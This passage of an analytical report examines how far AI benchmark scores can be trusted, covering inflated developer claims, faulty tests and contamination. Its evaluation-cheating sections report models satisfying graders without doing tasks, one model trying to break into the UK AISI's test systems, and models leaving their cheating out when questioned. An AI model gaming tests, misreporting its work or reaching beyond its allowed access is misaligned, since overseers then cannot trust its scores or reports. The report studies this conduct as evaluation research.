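| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
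|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For the last row, Epoch used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed, because the company had not published a GPQA score. That row is therefore not evidence about Mistral's honesty. The seven scores that developers did publish were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, and six of the seven were higher. If errors in either direction were equally likely, six or more out of seven would be too high about 6 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence of inflation.

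Epoch's test could not have caught a small exaggeration. A difference counted as significant only if it was at least about twice the standard error, a threshold of 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 points for Opus 4.1. A developer could have added three points to its score and probably passed. Combining the seven models gives a narrower range. If their errors are independent, the average inflation was probably between −0.9 and 3.1 points, which includes zero but excludes anything as large as five points.

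GPQA Diamond is easy to rerun, so a developer that publishes a false score risks being caught. When a test is harder to rerun, errors are more likely to go unnoticed and developers are more tempted to inflate their scores.

### A wider comparison found a larger gap

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study by Sam Donahue, a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR, compares developers' scores with outside testers' scores on 15 benchmarks. In the 194 cases Donahue found where both had scored the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' scores averaged 5.0 points higher (95 percent confidence interval: 3.51 to 6.55).

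American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly. The results page gives a p-value of 0.29, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 29 percent of the time. *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13. The data don't support the idea that Chinese companies exaggerate more, though neither p-value proves that the two groups are equally accurate.

Artificial Analysis, which tests models itself, supplied 5,031 of the scores. LLM Stats, which gathers developers' own claims, supplied 2,315, and Epoch AI's database supplied the other 353, half of them from developers. These sources use different names for the same companies, models and benchmarks, so Donahue had a language model match the names. If it was less than 85 percent confident of a match, it repeated the task three times, and the match stood only if all three answers agreed or a person approved it.

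Each pair then got a grade. In a gold pair, both testers used the same model version, benchmark version and test setup. In a silver pair, one of these points was uncertain. A bronze pair had a known difference in setup, so a gap between its two scores is poor evidence of exaggeration. Donahue threw out pairs where the model or the benchmark differed.

SPAR's *How We Built This* gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, whose developer reported 83.7 percent on GPQA Diamond, while Artificial Analysis measured 83.5. It calls this gap of 0.2 points typical of the average, but the project's average gap is 5.0 points. That may be a mistake, though most gaps could be tiny if a minority were very large. For example, if 150 of the 194 pairs had a gap of 0.2 points and the other 44 had a gap of 21.4, the average would still be 5.0. The project describes the gaps as skewed towards large positive values, and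 the width of the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. It would be wrong to take five points off every developer's score, because many scores probably need almost no correction and a few need a very large one.

SPAR also lists weaknesses in the method. The same language model checked all the uncertain matches, so it could have made the same mistake many times. An audit of the project found 27 problems, including a bias towards model versions that reason at length and an arbitrary rule for flagging extreme gaps. The comparison also cannot detect whether a model was trained on the test questions, because that would raise both scores in a pair.

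### Outside testers make mistakes too

Errors in outside testing probably account for some of the five-point gap, since most things that go wrong in a re-run lower the score. When Epoch AI sent the GPQA questions to several open models through different hosting companies, some hosts returned errors or cut off answers. The hosting was noticeably worse for GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than for an established model. Outside testers want to publish results for new models quickly, so they often test them when hosting is least reliable.

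The way a tester connects to a model can change its score even when nothing breaks. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, where a model deals with a simulated user, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one that many testers use. MiniMax's claim would have looked grossly exaggerated to a tester who used the standard interface.

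Harnesses have the largest effect on tests where a model has to carry out a long task. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model has to repair 500 software faults. According to Epoch AI, switching the harness changed GPT-5's score on this test by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Epoch recommends a standard harness for comparing models and a leading commercial product, such as Claude Code, for measuring how much the best models can do. Developers prefer the scores from the commercial product for their own models.

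Technical trouble can also change how many problems a score covers. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because it could not get the other 23 to work on its systems. If a model solved 70 percent of the 477, its score on all 500 would be between 67 and 71 percent, a range as wide as many of the leads that developers advertise.

### The o3 that OpenAI tested and the o3 it sold

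OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before it released the model. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that all existing models scored under 2 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He said o3 could get over 25 percent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing power for each problem. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested the released model and found that it scored about 10 percent, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

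OpenAI's score may have been higher than Epoch's because OpenAI used a better harness, more computing power or different problems. It tested o3 on 180 problems, while Epoch used a newer set of 290. If the newer set kept the original 180, the change of problems cannot fully explain the gap. A model that solved a quarter of the 180 would have 45 correct answers, so even if it failed every added problem it would score 15.5 percent on the 290, which is still higher than Epoch's result.

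A second test produced a similar result. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41 percent at low effort and 53 percent at medium effort on a set of visual puzzles. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that these scores are well below those of the December preview.

Wenda Zhou, who worked on the model at OpenAI, confirmed that the company had changed it before release. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes him as saying the changes made it "more cost efficient" and more useful in general. OpenAI's claim was probably true of the earlier system, but customers could not buy that system. Chen had mentioned the heavy computing, and OpenAI's December results included a lower score as well as the 25 percent, but nobody watching in December could have known that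 the model on sale would score less than half the advertised figure.

OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath from Epoch. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI could see many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, under a verbal promise not to train on them. Epoch had held back some problems so that it could still test models independently. It then published a result that embarrassed OpenAI, so a paid tester does not always produce the answer its client wants, though by that time the arrangement was public and Epoch had its own reputation to repair.

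### Meta's special version of Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and a version called Maverick ranked high on the chatbot leaderboard Arena. People had voted on "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had tuned to produce answers that people like, but Meta released a different version.

The leaderboard's operators published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and promised to add the released version of Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement on 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), they wrote that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect" and that they were changing their rules. Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that the released version then ranked below older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

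Meta's spokeswoman replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", in a statement preserved by the AI Incident Database. In Meta's defence, Arena did not forbid customised models, and the model's name included the word "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, also denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta did not say that the tested model differed from the one it was giving away.

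According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, that Meta's team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was setting up his own AI company and was openly critical of Meta's management, so he was not a neutral witness, but his account fits what Arena had already found.

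Maverick is also one of the seven models in Epoch AI's GPQA comparison. Its published score was 2.8 points too high, the largest excess of the seven but no larger than the standard error. Someone who had checked only GPQA would have concluded that Meta's figures were sound. A company can report one benchmark accurately and mislead people about another in the same launch, so one accurate score is limited evidence about the others.

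### The figures in the GPT-6 Astra launch

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the non-profit that owns the test, published its own results the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the 99.9 percent but also gives a score of 62.7 percent.

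The two scores come from different harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Under the standard harness, Astra had to redo much of its earlier reasoning.

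| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| Extra high | 59.3 percent | 98.4 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Medium | 38.6 percent | 98.4 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness run that scored 62.7 percent.

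The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's features learns more from the adapter's score, and any developer can copy the adapter because OpenAI documents those features. In a footnote to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI disclosed that it had changed two settings "to better match real-world performance" and said it had not aimed the changes at this test.

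OpenAI's comparison with other models was misleading. Its table put Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with the 62.7 percent Astra scored on that harness. That is still an eightfold improvement. TNW had itself published the misleading comparison on launch day. It also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 completed every level, so Anthropic's model was much closer to Astra than the table suggested. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from Google and Anthropic above 97 percent.

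OpenAI changed other numbers in the post after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page from that afternoon. A later copy shows that OpenAI undid most of the larger changes.

| Figure (percent) | First copy | Changed to | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, false statements in an internal test | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
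| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, hardest FrontierMath problems | 87.8 | 78 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same problems | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks on recent software flaws | 5.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, health questions | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 |

Some of the temporary figures made Astra look much better. Its lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6. Most of these mathematics scores are consistent with a test of 41 problems. If the test was that size, Fable 5.1's fall of nearly ten points was a difference of only four problems. Other changes raised the scores of Sol and Fable 5.1, which put Astra at a disadvantage. A company trying to deceive people would be unlikely to have made those changes or restored the old figures.

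OpenAI told Forlini that most test results vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run, and that it had corrected the post to give its "best estimate of available model performance". It explained that Sol's 11.5 percent came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. Its explanations for temporarily taking the post down were less convincing. It first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally cited a reason that it said it could not disclose but was unrelated to the scores.

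Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that companies can quickly re-run a test under different conditions to get a better number. They also complained that the system card gave "barely any details" about the test for false statements, not even how many questions it had. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads work on benchmarks at the company Snorkel AI, said he was not surprised that the scores changed, because models, settings and graders are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to state what had changed whenever they revise a number.

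In a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6 percent, its result at maximum effort with the adapter. The published score of 99.9 percent is its result at high effort. The change follows the rule in OpenAI's post that its scores "are the maximum at any effort", which here meant choosing the best of six results. The chosen score is 1.6 points above the average of the six, while the harness added 37 points.

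OpenAI also published unfavorable results. Its table shows Astra at 61.2 on an index of general ability compiled by Artificial Analysis, barely above Sol's 60.9 and behind Fable 5.1's 65.7. Astra also trailed Fable 5.1 by almost eight points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many subjects. The same post opened by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which gave readers a less accurate picture than the full table did.

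### Few published scores have an outside result beside them

OpenAI and Meta had to explain themselves because outsiders had tested the same models or saved the old page. Such outside checks are unusual. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. Outsiders also disagree with each other, so this does not mean that developers were wrong half the time.

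Developers also leave out details that an outsider would need to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues compared developer and third-party reports in cases where they had both, checking for basic settings such as the prompt and the maximum answer length. Third parties reported 16.6 percent of these details and developers reported none. This makes it hard to rule out differences in setup as the reason for a gap between scores.

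*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. Only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Many comparisons with rival models were also weak. Eight reports re-ran the rival models under one setup, as the French company Mistral did for its first model, while 22 copied at least some of the rivals' scores from elsewhere.

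Two AI models did the coding in that study, a third settled their disagreements, and a program checked that each quotation existed. No person had checked the results when Türkoğlu published them in November 2026, though the two models agreed well on these questions. The sample also leaves out the most commercially important models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which nobody can download. A report published on launch day cannot include tests that outsiders run afterwards, so the figure of eight in 40 shows how little outside evidence readers get at launch and excludes any that appears later.

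### Forecasts by company leaders

Developers also forecast what AI will do next, and those forecasts can be checked against events without a test harness. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Nearly everyone else had expected too little, including AI researchers, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Todd estimates that what company leaders said would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.

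Independent forecasters made some very large errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate. It reached that level in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

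Todd made the same mistake in the forecasts he registered in August 2025. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He had not been sure that the faster progress of 2024 would continue. He thinks he may have been too optimistic only about revenue. His median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, though the outcome is still within his confidence interval. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth.

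The leaders' predictions do much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which marks well-known predictions as right or wrong. It had settled five by August 2026, and the only one that came true was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included predictions for 2025 by the heads of three AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90 percent of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human.

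Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. If a leader predicts something within six months and it happens after nine, the Ledger marks a miss and Todd sees a small error. The Ledger also uses a tiny sample of five predictions, picked because they were the most prominent, and these are likely to be the most extreme. Whether Todd's "only a little" is fair depends on who relies on the forecast. A company that bought software promised within six months and waited 18 would not call the error small. A government that believed the researchers' date for solving a great mathematical problem would probably have been wrong by 28 years.

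Company leaders have an interest in promising rapid progress because it attracts investors and staff. But they also see models months before the public does, and they decide how much to spend on making their predictions come true. Either advantage could outweigh the bias. Todd's results cover only one period, when progress was unusually fast, so someone who always predicts fast progress would have done well without any special knowledge. The superforecasters had much less to gain from a high or low forecast, but their forecasts were less accurate than the company leaders'.

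## AI scores that can be repeated but still mislead

An outside tester who re-runs a benchmark normally uses the same questions, answer key and grading software as the developer. If any of these is faulty, both scores will be wrong by about the same amount, just as Newport's depth recorder had the same error as the Mark 14 torpedo. Comparing the two scores doesn't reveal a shared error, so Epoch AI's check of GPQA scores could not have detected such an error, however large.

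Finding such an error requires examining the test itself or comparing its scores with a different measure of the same ability. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, who wrote a new book on benchmarks, believes they are fundamentally broken but fixable. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found serious faults in several well-known tests, some of which made models look worse than they were.

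### A programming test with errors in both directions

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test it had built in 2024 from an older one. Each of the 500 problems is a real bug that programmers fixed in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies a set of hidden test programs. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were limiting the score.

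OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49, the test programs accepted only one way of making the repair. For example, one problem required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description had left out, such as the repair of two further faults. The other seven had other kinds of flaws.

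These flaws lower scores. If no honest repair could pass the tests for the 82 problems, a perfect programmer would solve 418 of the 500, or 83.6 percent, which would explain why progress had slowed just below that level. The 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole test, because OpenAI audited only problems that its model found hard. An audit of failures is also much better at finding test programs that reject good repairs than ones that accept bad repairs. Most of the programs that accept bad repairs would be among the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit.

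Contamination pushed scores up. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning correctly identified the software version that had introduced a setting that wasn't in the problem description. If the model solved all 31 problems from memory, contamination added 6.2 points to its score.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 rounds. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the worst cases for leaks. The exercise is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems in training, but it does not measure how many points they gained as a result.

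Later scores are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 95 percent in June 2026, according to Towards AI's *TAI #209*. It failed only about 25 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. It may have memorized the original repairs or accurately predicted what the projects' programmers would have done, or the engineers may have been too pessimistic. Fable 5 scored 80 percent on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement because models showed fewer signs of having been trained on it. SWE-bench Pro is also harder, so the 15-point difference does not measure contamination.

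OpenAI has a stake in which tests it tells the industry to use, but its evidence counted against its own model as well as its rivals'. Epoch AI's guide to the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the test "Flawed", though Epoch had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems had errors.

### Errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath

The mathematics test FrontierMath is less exposed to contamination because nearly all its problems are private. The exception is the part OpenAI commissioned. According to Epoch AI, that part has 300 problems, and OpenAI can read the solutions to all but 50.

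More widespread errors came to light in 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that the organisation released a new version on 12 June after addressing errors in 42 percent of the problems. It corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12, including seven of the 50 hardest.

Experts had reviewed every problem before Epoch AI used it, and second reviews that Epoch arranged for a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. But a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so a reviewer could easily approve a plausible answer without working it out again. Epoch found the higher error rate only when it used AI to help with the review. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that staff believed most of the flags were right. The final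 figure of 42 percent may also include milder errors.

An error in the answer key usually lowers scores, because the grader marks a correct answer wrong. If a third of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that can solve 90 percent of the problems will score only 60 percent, and every outside tester who uses the same key will get the same result.

Correcting the test can make progress look faster than it was. Todd recorded a rise from 40 percent in 2025 to 94 percent in 2026, and the test was corrected during that rise. If a third of the old problems were unanswerable, the model that scored 40 percent had solved about 60 percent of the sound ones. On that assumption, the real gain was about 34 points instead of 54, and the 2025 scores considerably understated how good models were at mathematics.

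A model that had memorised the faulty answer key would get marks for wrong answers. Testers could use this to look for contamination, since a model that worked out its own answers would rarely make the same odd mistake as the key.

Epoch has begun reviewing other organisations' tests too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, of eight benchmarks, Epoch passed one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to decide on four. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common such faults are.

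### Evaluation cheating

Some faults in a test matter only when a model finds and uses them. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards institute NIST, define evaluation cheating as when a model exploits a gap between what a task "is intended to measure" and how the test works in practice, and so makes the measurement invalid. The model may find the answer during the test, for instance online, or it may satisfy the grading software without doing the task. Unlike contamination in training, finding the answer during the test can happen even when the test is newer than the model.

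CAISI used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. On SWE-bench Verified and a cybersecurity test called Cybench, about 0.3 percent of runs succeeded by cheating. On a second cybersecurity test, 4.8 percent did. These figures are lower limits, because the tool could have missed cases.

An average of 0.3 percent can hide a larger effect on one model. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five of the 498 problems in SWE-bench Verified by satisfying the tests without properly fixing the code, which raised its score by one percentage point. It found no such cases for the other four models it checked. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. Failed attempts do not inflate a score, though they may take time the model could have used on the task.

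The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found frequent attempts to cheat in newer models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task. AISI used an AI monitor to search the records of its cybersecurity tests and found that every model it examined had tried to cheat in some of them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating as 14.1 percent. One model, given a task that a configuration error had made impossible, tried to get into AISI's test systems from outside. It set off a security alert but did no damage.

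The rate of cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, so AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large influence. When AISI asked the models afterwards what they had done, they often did not mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not a reliable guide either, because models sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

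AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing a capability score, and as far as they know, no cheating has inflated their published results. This is a much stronger check than re-running the test, because a second tester who looked only at the scores would count the same false successes as the first.

A model can also take a shortcut without breaking the rules. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe a task in which a model had to produce an efficient sorting procedure. The task description referred to a published design already known to be the best possible. The model wrote out that design, showed no sign of having searched for one, and got full marks. The researchers measure the effect of a shortcut as G = S_exploit − S_intended, the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. Where they could compare the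 two, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, with 1 being full marks.

Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks and found shortcuts in about two-thirds of the runs on one benchmark and two-thirds of the tasks on another. Those rates are far above CAISI's, partly because Shao and colleagues also count behaviour that no rule forbade. The values of G come only from cases where a shortcut was available and worked, so they do not mean that whole benchmarks are inflated by 45 points or more. The researchers relied on a language model to judge each case, although they checked its citations against the records.

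### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating made it almost impossible to measure one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's "50 percent time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR bases this estimate on the model's success rate across more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

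METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR's estimate of the model's capability therefore depended heavily on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
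| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

To see how the rules can produce such different answers, suppose the model attempts ten tasks that take a person 16 hours. Without cheating, it succeeds at four and fails at three. It cheats on the other three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if METR leaves those runs out, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Under the first rule, the time horizon is below 16 hours. Under the other two, it is above 16 hours, and METR has few longer tasks to measure how far above. The estimate then depends on extending a curve well beyond the data, which is how the upper limit in the middle row can exceed five years of full-time work.

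METR's usual rule treats the model as unable to do any task on which it cheated, so the 11.3-hour estimate is too low if the model sometimes cheats on tasks it could do honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with abilities it did not demonstrate. Leaving out the cheating runs is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could do as on tasks it could not. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the result.

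METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its best rivals. The inference is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores. The usual rule for scoring cheating would put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer, so even its rank among its rivals depends on which rule METR uses.

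Another tester using the same tasks and the usual rule would probably get about 11 hours. The interval of 5 to 40 hours covers chance variation under that rule and includes neither of the other estimates. To get a better measurement, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

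A sound test with no cheating can still cover too little of what users need. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra nearly level. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compares the two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. Graders judged the results by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, and none of the six models met the standard.

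Epoch had run an earlier round in October. Each model got one attempt at each of 11 tasks, such as designing a chart or planning a research project, with about the same background information as a new employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65 percent of the marking criteria. Epoch would have rejected or revised work of that quality from a person. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

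The models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that needed judgment. Benchmark designers tend to prefer clearly defined tasks because software can grade them. Hong and colleagues add that designers often choose a difficulty that separates new models from old ones, without comparing either with people.

Epoch's test is narrow too. If the November round also had 11 tasks, scoring 0 instead of 100 on two of them would lower a model's average by 18 points, so the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could come from very few tasks. Epoch is also a research organisation, and a law firm or a chip designer might get the opposite ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although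 they thought it was bad at software engineering.

Even the index hides such differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering. A company choosing a programming assistant by the overall score alone would pick the wrong model.

### Evidence that the gains are real

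Several of these faults made models look worse than they were, and none of them means that AI progress is an illusion. Poor testing setups also lowered scores. When Epoch AI improved its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and raised the limits on how much text models could use, the models' scores rose significantly. Epoch had repeated the test faithfully with its old setup but had been underestimating the models.

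Results on private problems are also evidence that the gains are real. Anthropic has no access to OpenAI's part of FrontierMath, so Fable 5.1 could not have reached 87.8 percent on the hardest problems by training on those solutions, unless they leaked.

New tests can also separate ability from memory. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of games at its basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, and the models' training data presumably included a great deal about it, so Epoch also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of games at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17 percent at the original's. The two rates are not directly comparable because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, but the model clearly did not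 depend only on training data about the original. The best human players win about 95 percent of games at the sequel's hardest setting.

AI systems have also improved rapidly at paid work, from a low level. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people compare each result with a professional's. When the index first appeared, the best AI system matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Fable 5, about twice the rate for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8. Fable 5's work was still worse than the professional's on about five projects in six. The newer models also had better harnesses, so the models themselves may not account for the whole increase.

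AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026. These solutions are stronger evidence, because no answer key existed for a model to memorise. They show what the best systems can achieve on some problems, but they do not show a customer how often a model will succeed at an ordinary task. Epoch's chart-making test may be more useful for that. Epoch dropped the task from its October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and its staff now use AI for part of that work.

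## Safety test results reported by AI developers

Epoch AI's old harness for running models on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, made them look less capable than they were. A developer has a strong reason to correct such a mistake on a programming test because it makes its model look worse. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the same mistake makes the model look safe, so the developer has less reason to correct it.

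These evaluations follow a common pattern. The developer picks a harm, such as a novice making a known pathogen, and decides which abilities would let a model make that harm much more likely. It chooses a test of those abilities, sets a threshold and runs the model. If the score is below the threshold, the developer concludes that it can release the model without its strongest safeguards.

Each step of a safety test can go wrong. The developer may overlook a harm or set the threshold too high. The test may measure textbook knowledge when the real obstacle is practical skill in the laboratory. The tester may give the model poor tools or only one try. Even an accurate score describes the model only on the day of the test, and users may later find better ways to use the model.

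### What a low score can prove

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a computer, for example, might have succeeded with more training, better software or a different prompt.

A test that finds no dangerous ability is some evidence that the model lacks one, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the testers were to find the ability if it existed. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A clean result lowers that chance to 9 percent if the testers would find the ability nine times out of ten when it exists, but only to 41 percent if they would find it three times out of ten.

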